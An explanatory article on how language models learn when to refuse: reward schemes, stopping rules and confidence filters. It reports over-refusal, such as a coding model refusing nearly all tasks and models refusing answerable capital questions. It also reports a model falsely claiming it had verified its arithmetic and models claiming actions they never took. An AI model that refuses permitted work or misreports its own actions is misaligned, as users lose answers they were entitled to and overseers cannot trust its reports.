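The revised attempts gave the best results, but their lead over groups of 16 was only 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points on a single attempt, and two of the four tests have just 30 problems each. In the last row's method, a copy of the model sees the right answer and guides the model's choice of each token. Both models did worse on a single attempt than with no training, so access to the right answer doesn't guarantee improvement.

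When training covered the full set of problems, the revised attempts raised Qwen3-8B's single-attempt accuracy to 35.8 percent, compared with 34.3 percent for groups of 16. So most of the improvement came from problems the model could already sometimes solve.

For missing facts, the known answer is even less useful. No reasoning leads from the museum visitor's question to the clock's serial number, so a corrected solution would have to invent the steps, which would teach the model to give unsupported answers. The model could memorize the number, but that wouldn't help with other clocks. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Even a grader that knew the right answers helped the models correct only about one answer in a hundred on new questions. Teaching the model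 to refuse makes more sense for such prompts.

### When refusing earns more than answering

Whether a model learns to refuse depends on how the rewards for a right answer, a refusal and a wrong answer compare. Suppose they are +1, 0 and −1. The average reward for answering is then

value of answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Refusing earns 0, so answering pays only when p is above 0.5. If a wrong answer instead costs L points, the value of answering is p − (1 − p)L. It is positive when

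p > L / (1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answering pays when p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model loses nothing by guessing, even when it has no hope of being right. A developer who thinks a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good would set L to 3, and the ideal model would then answer only when at least 75 percent sure.

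The threshold assumes that the user gets one answer and can't check it. With L = 1, the model should refuse the wedding seating task, because p is only 0.3. But the wedding planner can check several attempts, so a model trained with a penalty of 0.25 would be more useful, because it would still answer.

### A refusal reward that depends on the prompt

A refusal reward of zero is the same for a hopeless prompt and an easy one. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, make it depend on the model's success at each prompt:

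refusal reward = 1 − 2p

They reason that refusing avoids an expected loss of 1 − p and gives up an expected gain of p, so a refusal is worth 1 − 2p. That is about 1 for the museum clock, 0.4 for the wedding seating and −0.8 for a prompt that the model solves 90 percent of the time. The software estimates p as the fraction of the group's attempts that were correct, leaving out refusals.

With this reward, the threshold stays at p = 0.5, because answering is still worth 2p − 1 and refusing is worth 1 − 2p, which is higher exactly when p is below 0.5. But the difference between answering and refusing doubles, so this reward pushes the model harder in the same direction as the fixed reward.

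Putting the new reward straight into the GRPO formula makes the model learn less from a rare success on a hard prompt. Suppose a group contains one correct answer, five wrong ones and two refusals. With a refusal reward of zero, the correct answer has an advantage of about 2.1. The estimate of p is 1/6, so the new refusal reward is 0.67, which raises the group average and lowers the correct answer's advantage to about 1.5. When Pan, Zhao and colleagues tested this approach, average accuracy fell from 67.1 to 66.3 percent. TIAR avoids the problem by calculating all the advantages with a refusal reward of zero, then adding 1 − 2p to the advantage of each refusal. In the example, each refusal's advantage rises from 0.7 to about 1.4, and the correct answer's stays at 2.1.

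The evidence that this improves refusals is weak. Pan, Zhao and colleagues trained models on 656 factual questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions. Their refusal score combined the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. TIAR beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions, close to what chance would produce, and average accuracy was nearly the same. Each result comes from a single training run. Adding all of the adjustment or none of it worked about equally well, but when they added 0.3 times the adjustment, both accuracy and the refusal score collapsed.

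TIAR also can't help if the model never refuses. If all eight attempts at the clock prompt are invented serial numbers, TIAR has no refusal whose advantage it can raise, so the model again learns nothing from the group.

### Turning failed attempts into refusals

Guan and colleagues solve this by writing the missing refusals themselves. They studied Countdown puzzles with three to eight numbers, which get harder as more numbers are added. Depending on difficulty, 57 to 68 percent of the models' failures were derivations that looked plausible but contained an error. In another 30 to 40 percent, the model kept trying new combinations without end. In the rest, the model repeated the same steps, a failure that became less common as the puzzles got harder.

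In one example of a plausible derivation, the model had to make 17 from 8, 12, 74, 88, 74, 67, 10 and 6. Its expression equaled 17 but used the 6 twice. The model then checked its work by listing the numbers, and reported that it had used each one once.

Guan and colleagues' training method, CaRL, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. For every wrong attempt, the software makes a second version that keeps the reasoning but replaces the final answer with an apology, and the model summarizes how far it got. This refusal earns 0 and joins the group of attempts alongside the original. Since the reasoning is the same in both, the model can learn that it should have ended differently.

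They trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown puzzles with four, six and eight numbers, then tested it on new ones:

| Training | Correct | Refused | Wrong answers as a share of all non-correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 13.9% | 65.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.1% | 0.3% | 99% |
| The same three rewards, without added refusals | 62.7% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Imitating selected solutions and refusals | 59.1% | 35.2% | 17% |
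| CaRL | 61.0% | 37.2% | 7% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning gave refusals and wrong answers the same reward, so it did not train the model to refuse. The model solved more puzzles than before, but wrong answers also rose from about 26 to 36 percent of all responses. CaRL reduced them to 2 or 3 percent and kept accuracy slightly above its original level.

The rewards alone had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B's refusals. They worked for the larger Qwen3-14B, lowering the figure in the last column from 79 to 23 percent, but CaRL lowered it to 1 percent. The added refusals therefore mattered for both models.

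Guan and colleagues tested whether the models had learned something general by giving them Sudoku puzzles, which were not part of the training. For Qwen3-8B, CaRL reduced the share of non-correct responses that were wrong answers from 89 to 43 percent, while accuracy barely changed, from 46.9 to 46.3 percent. For Qwen3-14B, the share fell from 80 to 36 percent, but accuracy also fell, from 50.8 to 44.9 percent. The version of Qwen3-8B that had imitated selected solutions and refusals solved no Sudoku puzzles and refused 95 percent of them. It had apparently learned to refuse unfamiliar puzzles rather than those it couldn't solve.

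According to the paper's text, untrained models never refused at any level of difficulty, but in the results table the untrained Qwen3-8B refused 13.9 percent of the Countdown puzzles and 10.6 percent of the Sudoku puzzles. Guan and colleagues don't explain the difference. They tried prompts with and without permission to refuse, and the table's results may come from a prompt that gave permission.

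The Sudoku refusal rates also conflict with other figures in the same table. Guan and colleagues report a reliability score that counts each correct answer as one and each refusal as a half. Together with accuracy, this score implies that Qwen3-8B refused about 6 percent of the Sudoku puzzles before CaRL and 31 percent after, not the 10.6 and 36.6 percent in the table. Either way, wrong answers became a much smaller share of non-correct responses, falling from 80 to 32 percent if the table's refusal rates are right, or from 89 to 43 percent if the implied rates are.

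Results on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, suggest that Qwen3-8B mostly refused questions it would otherwise have answered wrong. Its accuracy fell only from 59.9 to 58.3 percent after CaRL, although its reliability score implies that it refused about 19 percent of the questions. Refusing that many at random would have lowered accuracy by about 11 points.

### How the group separates bad luck from inability

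CaRL turns every wrong attempt into a refusal, even on a prompt that the model usually gets right. Whether this makes the model more likely to refuse depends on the other attempts in the group. The following calculation isn't in Guan and colleagues' paper, but it follows from their published algorithm.

Suppose the model makes G attempts, of which k are correct and the rest are wrong. The software adds one refusal for each wrong attempt, so the group grows to G + (G − k) = 2G − k responses. The correct attempts contribute k points, the wrong ones take away G − k, and the refusals contribute nothing. The average is therefore

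group average = (2k − G) / (2G − k)

A refusal earns 0, so it beats the average only if the average is negative, which means that k must be below G/2. Guan and colleagues used groups of 16:

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Group average | Refusal's reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 4 | −0.29 | +0.29 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| 15 | +0.82 | −0.82 |

If 15 attempts succeed and one fails, the added refusal scores well below average, and training makes it less likely. If all 16 fail, the refusals score above average and the wrong answers below it, so the model learns to refuse from a group that would give no training signal under ordinary GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of these advantages but not their signs. If the model also refuses on its own, training makes refusals more likely only when there are fewer correct answers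 than wrong ones.

The software can still be wrong by chance. Answering is better when p = 0.6, but a group of 16 favors refusing 14 percent of the time. When p = 0.8, this happens in about one group in 700.

The rule also treats the seating much like the clock. When p = 0.3, 93 percent of groups favor refusing, because the rewards set the threshold at one half. "Inability" here means that the model usually fails, which is a much weaker condition than the task being beyond its capability.

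### When the penalty is too high

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested what happens when the penalty for a wrong answer is high enough that refusing scores better on average than answering. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school math, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. If the model answers correctly with probability p, refusing scores better when L is above p/(1 − p). Before training, the model was right on 70 percent of the problems it answered, which puts this threshold at about 2.3.

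With a penalty of about 9, the model ended both training runs answering at most 3 percent of new problems, although it had been right more than twice as often as it was wrong. With a penalty of about 3, which was also above the predicted limit, the model kept answering in the only run.

Bottman and Oblomkov explain the second result as a race between two effects of training. When refusing brings more reward than answering, the model starts to refuse more and attempt less. But the reward also favors correct attempts over wrong ones, so p rises as long as the model still makes some attempts. If p passes the threshold before the attempts stop, answering brings more reward again and the model recovers.

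They tested the explanation on a logic task in which the safe choice was to claim, without proof, that a statement followed from given rules. The alternative was to show that it didn't follow, which earned a reward only if a checker accepted the argument. For comparison, other runs rewarded these arguments at random, with the same average reward at the start, so better arguments earned nothing extra. When the reward was 5 percent below the threshold, all four runs with the checker recovered and all the runs with random rewards collapsed. They made no such comparison for refusals in math, so the race is only a likely explanation there.

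The experiment also suggests starting training with generous rewards for attempts and tightening them later. On a harder version of the logic task, three runs that began this way chose the honest answer at least 67 percent of the time after the change. Three runs that started with the tighter rewards fell to between 4 and 15 percent before partly recovering. The equivalent for refusals would be to start with a small penalty for wrong answers and raise it once the model has improved, but Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test that.

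With a penalty of 9, an ideal model would still answer any problem that it solved more than 90 percent of the time. Collapse is still possible because training changes the same model for every prompt, so learning to refuse hard problems can also make refusals more likely on easy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this kind of spillover in models that judged whether programs contained bugs. When the reward for finding a bug was too high, the models also began to report bugs that weren't there. The share of correct programs recognized as correct fell from 80 to 45 percent for one model and from 74 to 52 percent for the other.

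Spillover may also explain why the three rewards alone removed Qwen3-8B's refusals in Guan and colleagues' experiment. When the untrained model answered a Countdown puzzle, it was right 69 percent of the time, so answering earned reward on average, and training could have made it more likely on every puzzle. But Qwen3-14B was right just as often and learned to refuse, so spillover can't be the whole explanation.

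A small reward for refusing can also lead a model to refuse almost every task. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a programming model with a reward of 1 for a correct program, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for a refusal. Refusing had the higher expected reward only when the model's chance of writing a correct program was below 0.1. Yet after training, the model refused 97.5 percent of the validation tasks and all 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

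The GRPO formula may explain this. If a group contains one refusal worth 0.1 and seven wrong programs worth 0, dividing by the standard deviation gives the refusal an advantage of about 2.6. A correct program worth 1 among seven wrong ones gets the same advantage. On tasks the model never solves, the small reward therefore pushes it toward refusing as strongly as a full reward would, and this tendency to refuse could spill over to tasks it can solve. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

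### When the checker rejects correct answers

A model can also learn to refuse questions it answers correctly if the grader wrongly rejects its answers. Yue and Vance gave 1 point for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". As with rewards of +1, 0 and −1, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when the chance of acceptance is above 50 percent.

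In some runs, the grader was a language model with no reference answers. At its normal setting, it accepted so many wrong answers that the models being trained never learned to refuse. Yue and Vance therefore made it stricter, until it accepted only 35 percent of the answers a model gave before training.

The strict grader made Llama-3.1-8B stop answering most questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. Before training, the model correctly named 187 of these capitals that did not appear in the training questions. Afterward, it refused to name 98 percent of them, but still named the capitals of nearly all present-day states. The 750 training questions included only twelve capitals of former states that Llama got right, and the grader had rejected eleven of those answers. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because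 it gave the answer a 96 percent chance of being correct, and the strict setting required more than 98 percent.

A correct answer that the grader always rejects has the same effect on training as a wrong answer. If the grader rejects "Rome" every time it appears in a group of eight attempts, any "I don't know" in that group scores above the group's average.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed the verdicts on just those twelve answers. With an otherwise more lenient grader, Llama refused on 5 percent of the other former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve and on 90 percent when it rejected them all. With strict grading, Llama refused on 85 percent even when the grader rejected only four of the twelve.

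Total scores didn't show the gap. Some models were trained by language-model graders, and others by an equally strict grader that rejected answers at random. Both groups refused about the same number of questions that they could answer, but the refusals fell on different subjects. Combining five language-model graders by majority vote didn't help, because they rejected the same answers. Yue and Vance recommend sorting refusals by type of question, and checking before training which kinds of correct answer the grader rejects.

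An answer key can cause the same trouble. On one set of questions, the key marked 37 to 39 percent of the right answers wrong because their wording didn't match the reference. This happened across all kinds of questions, and four of six training runs with Qwen2.5-7B ended with the model saying "I don't know" to everything.

Yue and Vance got better results by using each model's own answers to grade it. Before training, the model answered each question 32 times. If at least 20 of the answers agreed, training rewarded that answer, and otherwise it rewarded only "I don't know". Across six combinations of model and question set, this method scored within 0.2 points of training with the answer key, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama refused only 11 percent of the questions about former capitals that it could answer. The method works less well for an overconfident model. On one question set, Qwen's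 answers were right half the time only when 29 of the 32 agreed, so a threshold of 20 rewarded too many wrong answers. Choosing the threshold therefore still requires some questions with known answers.

### Checking whether the refused prompts were really too hard

A simple way to judge a refusal is to block it and see what the model answers instead. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for about 95 percent of the former states it had refused to answer about, so the training had barely affected what it knew. But in the four runs where Qwen refused everything, it was right only 4 percent of the time with refusals blocked, compared with 26 percent before training, so those models had lost knowledge as well.

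Agarwal and colleagues used the same test on a programming model they had trained together with an auditor, a second model that looked for bugs in the first model's programs. During training, software switched between eight sets of rewards for the two models, depending on which worked best. The share of validation attempts that produced a wrong program fell from 62 to 29 percent, partly because the programming model refused more often.

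They then forced the trained model to write a program for every task:

| Tasks | Failures on tasks it had refused | Failures on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Validation tasks | 86% | 58% |
| LiveCodeBench | 99% | 85% |

The model mostly refused tasks that it would have failed. When it was forced to write programs for the validation tasks it had refused, 14 percent passed, so it had refused some tasks that it could solve. On LiveCodeBench, only 1 percent passed, but the tasks were so hard for this model that even refusing at random would have been justified 85 percent of the time. The results come from a single training run.

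The test can mislead on prompts that a model solves only occasionally. If the model refuses to plan the wedding seating and its one forced attempt is bad, the refusal looks justified, even though ten attempts would probably have included a good plan.

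## Choosing between another sample, a revision and a refusal

Someone using a finished model can't change its training but can decide what to do after a failed attempt. The wedding planner can check every seating, so whether to try again depends on the chance that the next one is good, the effort needed to make it and the value of a good plan. The museum visitor can't check any serial number and can only decide whether to accept an answer.

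### When to stop sampling with a reliable checker

Let a correct answer be worth 1, and let c be the cost of one attempt, including the check. If a good plan saves the planner $10 of work and an attempt costs 50 cents, c is 0.05. Let q be the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds. Another attempt is worthwhile as long as

q > c

The planner only has to consider the next attempt. Each failure lowers q, so once an attempt isn't worth making, no later one will be.

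The value of q depends on what the planner assumed about p before the first attempt. Suppose all values of p from 0 to 1 were equally likely. The chance that n attempts all fail is then 1/(n + 1), and the chance that n + 1 attempts all fail is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a prompt with n failures fails again, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). What remains is the chance of success:

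q = 1/(n + 2)

After 17 failures, q is 1/19, or 5.3 percent, so one more attempt is worthwhile. After 18 failures, q is exactly 5 percent, so another attempt would bring no net gain and the planner can stop.

Now take the earlier example in which 20 percent of prompts are impossible and the rest have p = 0.3. Out of 100 prompts, all 20 impossible ones and 80 × 0.7^n solvable ones remain after n failures, so

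q = 0.3 × (80 × 0.7^n) / (20 + 80 × 0.7^n)

This is 5.6 percent after eight failures and 4.2 percent after nine, so the planner should stop after nine. The table shows the stopping point for other costs and assumptions.

| Cost of an attempt (c) | All values of p equally likely | 20% impossible, the rest p = 0.3 | 20% impossible, the rest p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8 failures | 6 failures | Don't start |
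| 0.05 | 18 failures | 9 failures | Don't start |
| 0.01 | 98 failures | 14 failures | 55 failures |

The stopping points differ because how strongly nine failures suggest an impossible prompt depends on how p is distributed. If all values of p are equally likely, many prompts have a p of 0.05 or 0.1, and nine failures are normal for them. If every solvable prompt has p = 0.3, nine failures almost always mean that the prompt is impossible. In the last column, even the first attempt has only a 4 percent chance of success, which is too low if an attempt costs 0.05.

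A wrong assumption can reduce the average gain a little or a lot. With c = 0.05 and solvable prompts at p = 0.3, a limit of nine attempts gains an average of 0.55 per prompt after subtracting c for each attempt. A limit of 18 gains 0.49, while refusing after one failure gains only 0.19. Wrongly assuming that solvable prompts are easy can lose more than doubling the limit does in this example. With c = 0.01 and solvable prompts at p = 0.05, the best limit of 55 attempts gains 0.49, and a limit of 14 gains 0.30. Records of how often the model solved similar prompts are therefore a better starting point than assuming that solvable prompts are easy or hard.

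The rule also changes if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts one in twenty wrong answers, and an accepted error does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The next attempt has an expected harm of (1 − q) × 0.05 × 4 in addition to its cost, c. With c = 0.05, another attempt is worthwhile only if q is above 20.8 percent. In the example with p = 0.3, the planner should stop after two rejections instead of nine.

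A revision still has to be more likely to succeed than the fresh attempts that the same money would buy, but each failure lowers the estimated chance that those attempts will succeed. If all values of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, are equally likely at first, two fresh attempts have a 67 percent chance of producing at least one success. After five failures, that chance falls to 25 percent.

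### Setting the point of refusal without a checker

Without a checker, nobody can pick out a correct attempt, but several attempts can still help to estimate the chance that the model's answer is right. The user should accept the answer only if that chance is above a threshold, which should be higher when a wrong answer would do more harm.

The simplest way to estimate the chance that an answer is right is to sample several answers and count how many agree. Suppose a developer samples ten answers to each of 500 old questions with known answers. The most common answer is right 45 percent of the time when five or six samples agree, 70 percent when seven or eight agree, and 90 percent when nine or ten agree. If users need a 75 percent chance of being right, the system should refuse unless at least nine samples agree. Ten guesses at the museum clock would probably give ten different numbers,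 so the system would refuse.

Asking the model whether its answer is true takes less compute. The software shows the model the answer and compares the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False" to get a score. This score is often too high, so the developer uses old questions to fit a curve that converts each score into the share of answers with that score that were right.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested such scores on Qwen3-14B. They also trained a selector on 8,000 answers already marked right or wrong. The selector is a separately adapted copy of the model that predicts whether an answer is right. They applied every method to the same answers. A right answer earned 1 − τ points, a wrong one lost τ points and a refusal scored zero, where the threshold τ is the required chance of being right. The table shows the average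 results for thresholds of 65 and 85 percent on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answered | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answered | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own score | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −0.229 |
| The same, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
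| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Refusing everything | 0% | n/a | 0 | 0% | n/a | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the calibrated score did and made fewer errors. Most of the extra answers came at the 85 percent threshold, where only two answers out of 2,000 passed on the calibrated score. On NQ-Open, every method did worse than refusing every question. Terven and colleagues had calibrated the scores only on TriviaQA, and a score that meant "probably right" there greatly overstated the chance of a correct answer on NQ-Open. A developer therefore needs to calibrate the scores on questions with known answers that are similar to those users will ask.

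Grading errors caused part of the poor result on NQ-Open. A person helped by ChatGPT reviewed 150 responses from both sets and judged 40 answers right that the automatic grader had marked wrong. With those corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether it was better or worse than refusing everything. The selector's advantage on TriviaQA hardly changed.

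Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, asked whether a model should learn to refuse at all. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters only to answer correctly, then withheld the answers with the lowest confidence scores. The best scores came from a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. They compared this approach with three methods that train the model to refuse, each time matching the share of questions the other method left unanswered.

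With the filter, the share of wrong answers was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, the strongest of the three methods, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with the other two. The lead over TruthRL came entirely from Qwen3-8B, and on the other two models the filter did slightly worse than TruthRL on average.

The filter's practical advantage is that its threshold can change after training, so a medical service and a quiz app could use the same model with different thresholds. In contrast, when TruthRL retrained its models with three different rewards for refusing, the share of questions answered changed by less than five points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set.

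Neither a majority vote nor any threshold on agreement or confidence removes consistent errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer in most samples. In the invented example, one answer in ten is still wrong when nine or ten samples agree, and requiring more agreement would not remove those errors. The model's confidence score has a similar weakness because models often miss their own mistakes. A selector trained on marked answers could learn which kinds of question the model gets wrong with confidence, but only if its training data includes such questions.

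### When searching replaces a refusal with an answer

Instead of refusing, a model could look for outside information. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HopRefusalBench* with 889 questions that take two to five steps to work through and have no valid answer. Some contain a false premise, some ask for a fact that nobody knows, and others leave out necessary details. They gave ten models each question twice, once without search and once with up to eight searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A response counted as correct only if it refused and identified the actual flaw, or if it asked for the missing detail.

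None of the questions can be answered, so the correct response is to refuse. When models could search, they no longer correctly refused between 20.4 and 67.3 percent of the questions they had correctly refused without search, depending on the model. Among the questions they had not correctly refused without search, they correctly refused between 4.2 and 16.9 percent with it.

The two ranges have different denominators, so comparing them doesn't show the net effect. Qwen3.6-27B correctly refused about 306 questions without search. With search, it lost about 206 of those refusals and gained about 44 new ones, so its rate fell from 34.4 to 16.2 percent. Qwen3.5-397B lost 20.4 percent of its correct refusals but gained 16.9 percent of the larger group it hadn't correctly refused, so its rate rose from 41.4 to 42.9 percent. It was the only one of the ten models that improved. Some refusals might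 also have changed in a second run without search, but chance alone would not explain the fall in the other nine.

The models failed in different ways. With search, GPT-5.4 answered 72.7 percent of the questions as if they were valid. Qwen3.6-27B did so on only 26.1 percent, but on another 54.8 percent it used all its searches without replying. Xie and colleagues did not ask for a reply after the last search. A deployed system could reserve its last step for a refusal, so that the user gets an explanation instead of nothing.

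When the models did decline, they identified the right flaw in 84.7 to 98.4 percent of cases, as judged by another language model. Their main difficulty was therefore deciding to refuse. Because the test has no answerable questions, it doesn't show how many good answers models would lose by refusing more readily, or how often search helps with ordinary questions.

### Whether refusals track what a model knows

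An instruction such as "say so if you don't know" leaves the decision to the model, so it works well only if the model refuses the questions it would get wrong. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, measured this with a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of answering it wrongly. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals and errors are unrelated.

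Each model could refuse questions in a first pass, then had to answer the refused ones in a second pass. The correlation was estimated with a statistical model from the numbers of right and wrong answers in each group. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the index ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Frequent refusal did not guarantee accuracy, since Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 93 percent of the questions and was still wrong on 63 percent of those it answered.

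Cautious instructions mostly changed how often models refused. In tests with four different prompts, the refusal rates of five models varied by 43 to 204 percent of their average. The index varied by less than 20 percent for four of the models and by 42 percent for the fifth. So telling a model to be careful can reduce wrong answers, but it also makes the model withhold right ones, and it hardly improves the model's choice of which answers to withhold. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose better.

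Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, studied a different kind of refusal. They told seven models to argue for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and some declined. Models did not decline much more often on questions they had answered correctly than on those they had got wrong. The difference ranged from −2.9 to +6.2 percentage points, so declining was little evidence that a model knew the right answer.

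In a new session, the models received one of these arguments after answering the same question correctly. They abandoned between 17.5 and 97.3 percent of their correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B had declined to write 41 percent of the arguments, more than any other model, and also abandoned its correct answers most often. GPT-5.1 had declined almost none and abandoned 23 percent of its correct answers.

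A user who tests a model's answer by arguing against it may therefore talk the model out of a right answer. Nikeghbal and colleagues did not test whether models give up wrong answers even more readily. If they do, a changed answer would still be some evidence that the first one was wrong. The models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to persuade.

### What a useful refusal contains

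A bare "I don't know" avoids a wrong answer but leaves the user no closer to a solution. A refusal is more useful if it includes what the model tried, how far it got, what remains unverified and what information would help. For the wedding, it might read: "I made nine plans and checked each against your list. The best one meets every condition except that Ben sits next to Carla. I have not shown that meeting every condition is impossible. If two of the conditions are only preferences, I can try again without them once you tell me which ones."

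Nine attempts are few enough that someone with more money might continue. The planner may also find the near miss acceptable or easy to repair by hand.

The report has to be accurate. Models sometimes claim actions they never took, so the software should take the number of attempts and the results of the checks from its own records. The model can add what it thinks went wrong, clearly marked as a guess. A partial result should also be labelled as partial, since a reader may mistake fluent but unchecked work for an answer.

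### The cost of refusing solvable prompts

Even a well-explained refusal deprives the user of a right answer if the model could have given one. Zhang and colleagues report how many withheld answers were right when they applied several filters to the three models before any further training. Every filter withheld the same share of answers, 44 percent on average. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

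| Filter | Right answers among those withheld | Right answers withheld per 100 questions | Wrong answers withheld per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 41% | 14.5 | 29.7 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 25% | 8.5 | 35.7 |
| Semantic entropy | 15% | 5.6 | 38.6 |

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers agree in meaning. The software draws ten more answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. The entropy is zero if all ten agree and highest if all ten differ.

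With semantic entropy, the refusals are worthwhile overall if a wrong answer does more than about 15 percent as much harm as a right answer does good. With token probabilities, the figure is 49 percent. A better estimate of confidence therefore withholds fewer right answers for each wrong one, though it takes more computing. Both figures cover all the withheld answers together, and those just below the threshold are probably right more often than the rest.

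When a checker is available, as it is for the seating, there is much less reason to accept this loss.

### Three cases

**Code with tests.** A developer wants a function that converts delivery times between time zones. A working version is worth $10, and each attempt costs 50 cents, including the tests. Five attempts fail, four of them on the same test, for a date when the clocks change. If all values of p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, were equally likely at first, the next attempt has a one in seven chance of working. That makes it worth about $1.43 on average, which is more than it costs, so it is too early to refuse.

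Revising the function using the test's error message costs as much as two new attempts, which together have a 25 percent chance of success. In the developer's experience, such revisions work 40 percent of the time, so revising is the better choice. If the revised function passes, the developer should also try some dates that are not in the tests, because a program that passes after several failures is more likely to have a bug that the tests miss. If the function will decide when the company charges its customers, an undetected bug could cause far more than $10 of harm, and the developer should stop sooner or pay for better tests.

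A local historian asks a model what year a small theater burned down, and the model has no access to documents. Of ten sampled answers, seven are 1911, two are 1913 and one is 1907. By the invented figures above, an answer with this much agreement is right 70 percent of the time. The historian is writing a guidebook, and a wrong date would do three times as much harm as a right one would do good, so the model should give a date only if it has more than a 75 percent chance of being right.

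The model should refuse to state a date as fact. More samples would measure the agreement more precisely, and a revision would work from the same memory, so neither would supply the missing evidence. But the model can mention 1911 as an unconfirmed lead and suggest looking in the local newspaper from that year. If all ten samples had contained 1911, the system would have given that date, even though the model might have learned it from a widely copied mistake.

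A student asks for a proof that a certain procedure always ends. The model writes eight proofs, and all eight conclude that it does. Their agreement isn't evidence that any of the proofs is correct, because the question already stated the conclusion. The student can't follow the hardest step, and the model approves all eight when it reviews them, so no one has reliably checked the proofs.

If someone can translate the statement into Lean, the student has a reliable checker and can use the stopping rule. Otherwise, a program could run the procedure on thousands of small cases. This could disprove the claim by finding a case that repeats forever, but it could not prove the claim. If nobody can check the argument, the model should decline to call it a proof. It can still give the student the clearest version as an unverified draft, point out the step that the whole argument depends on and ask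 for an expert in the field to examine it.
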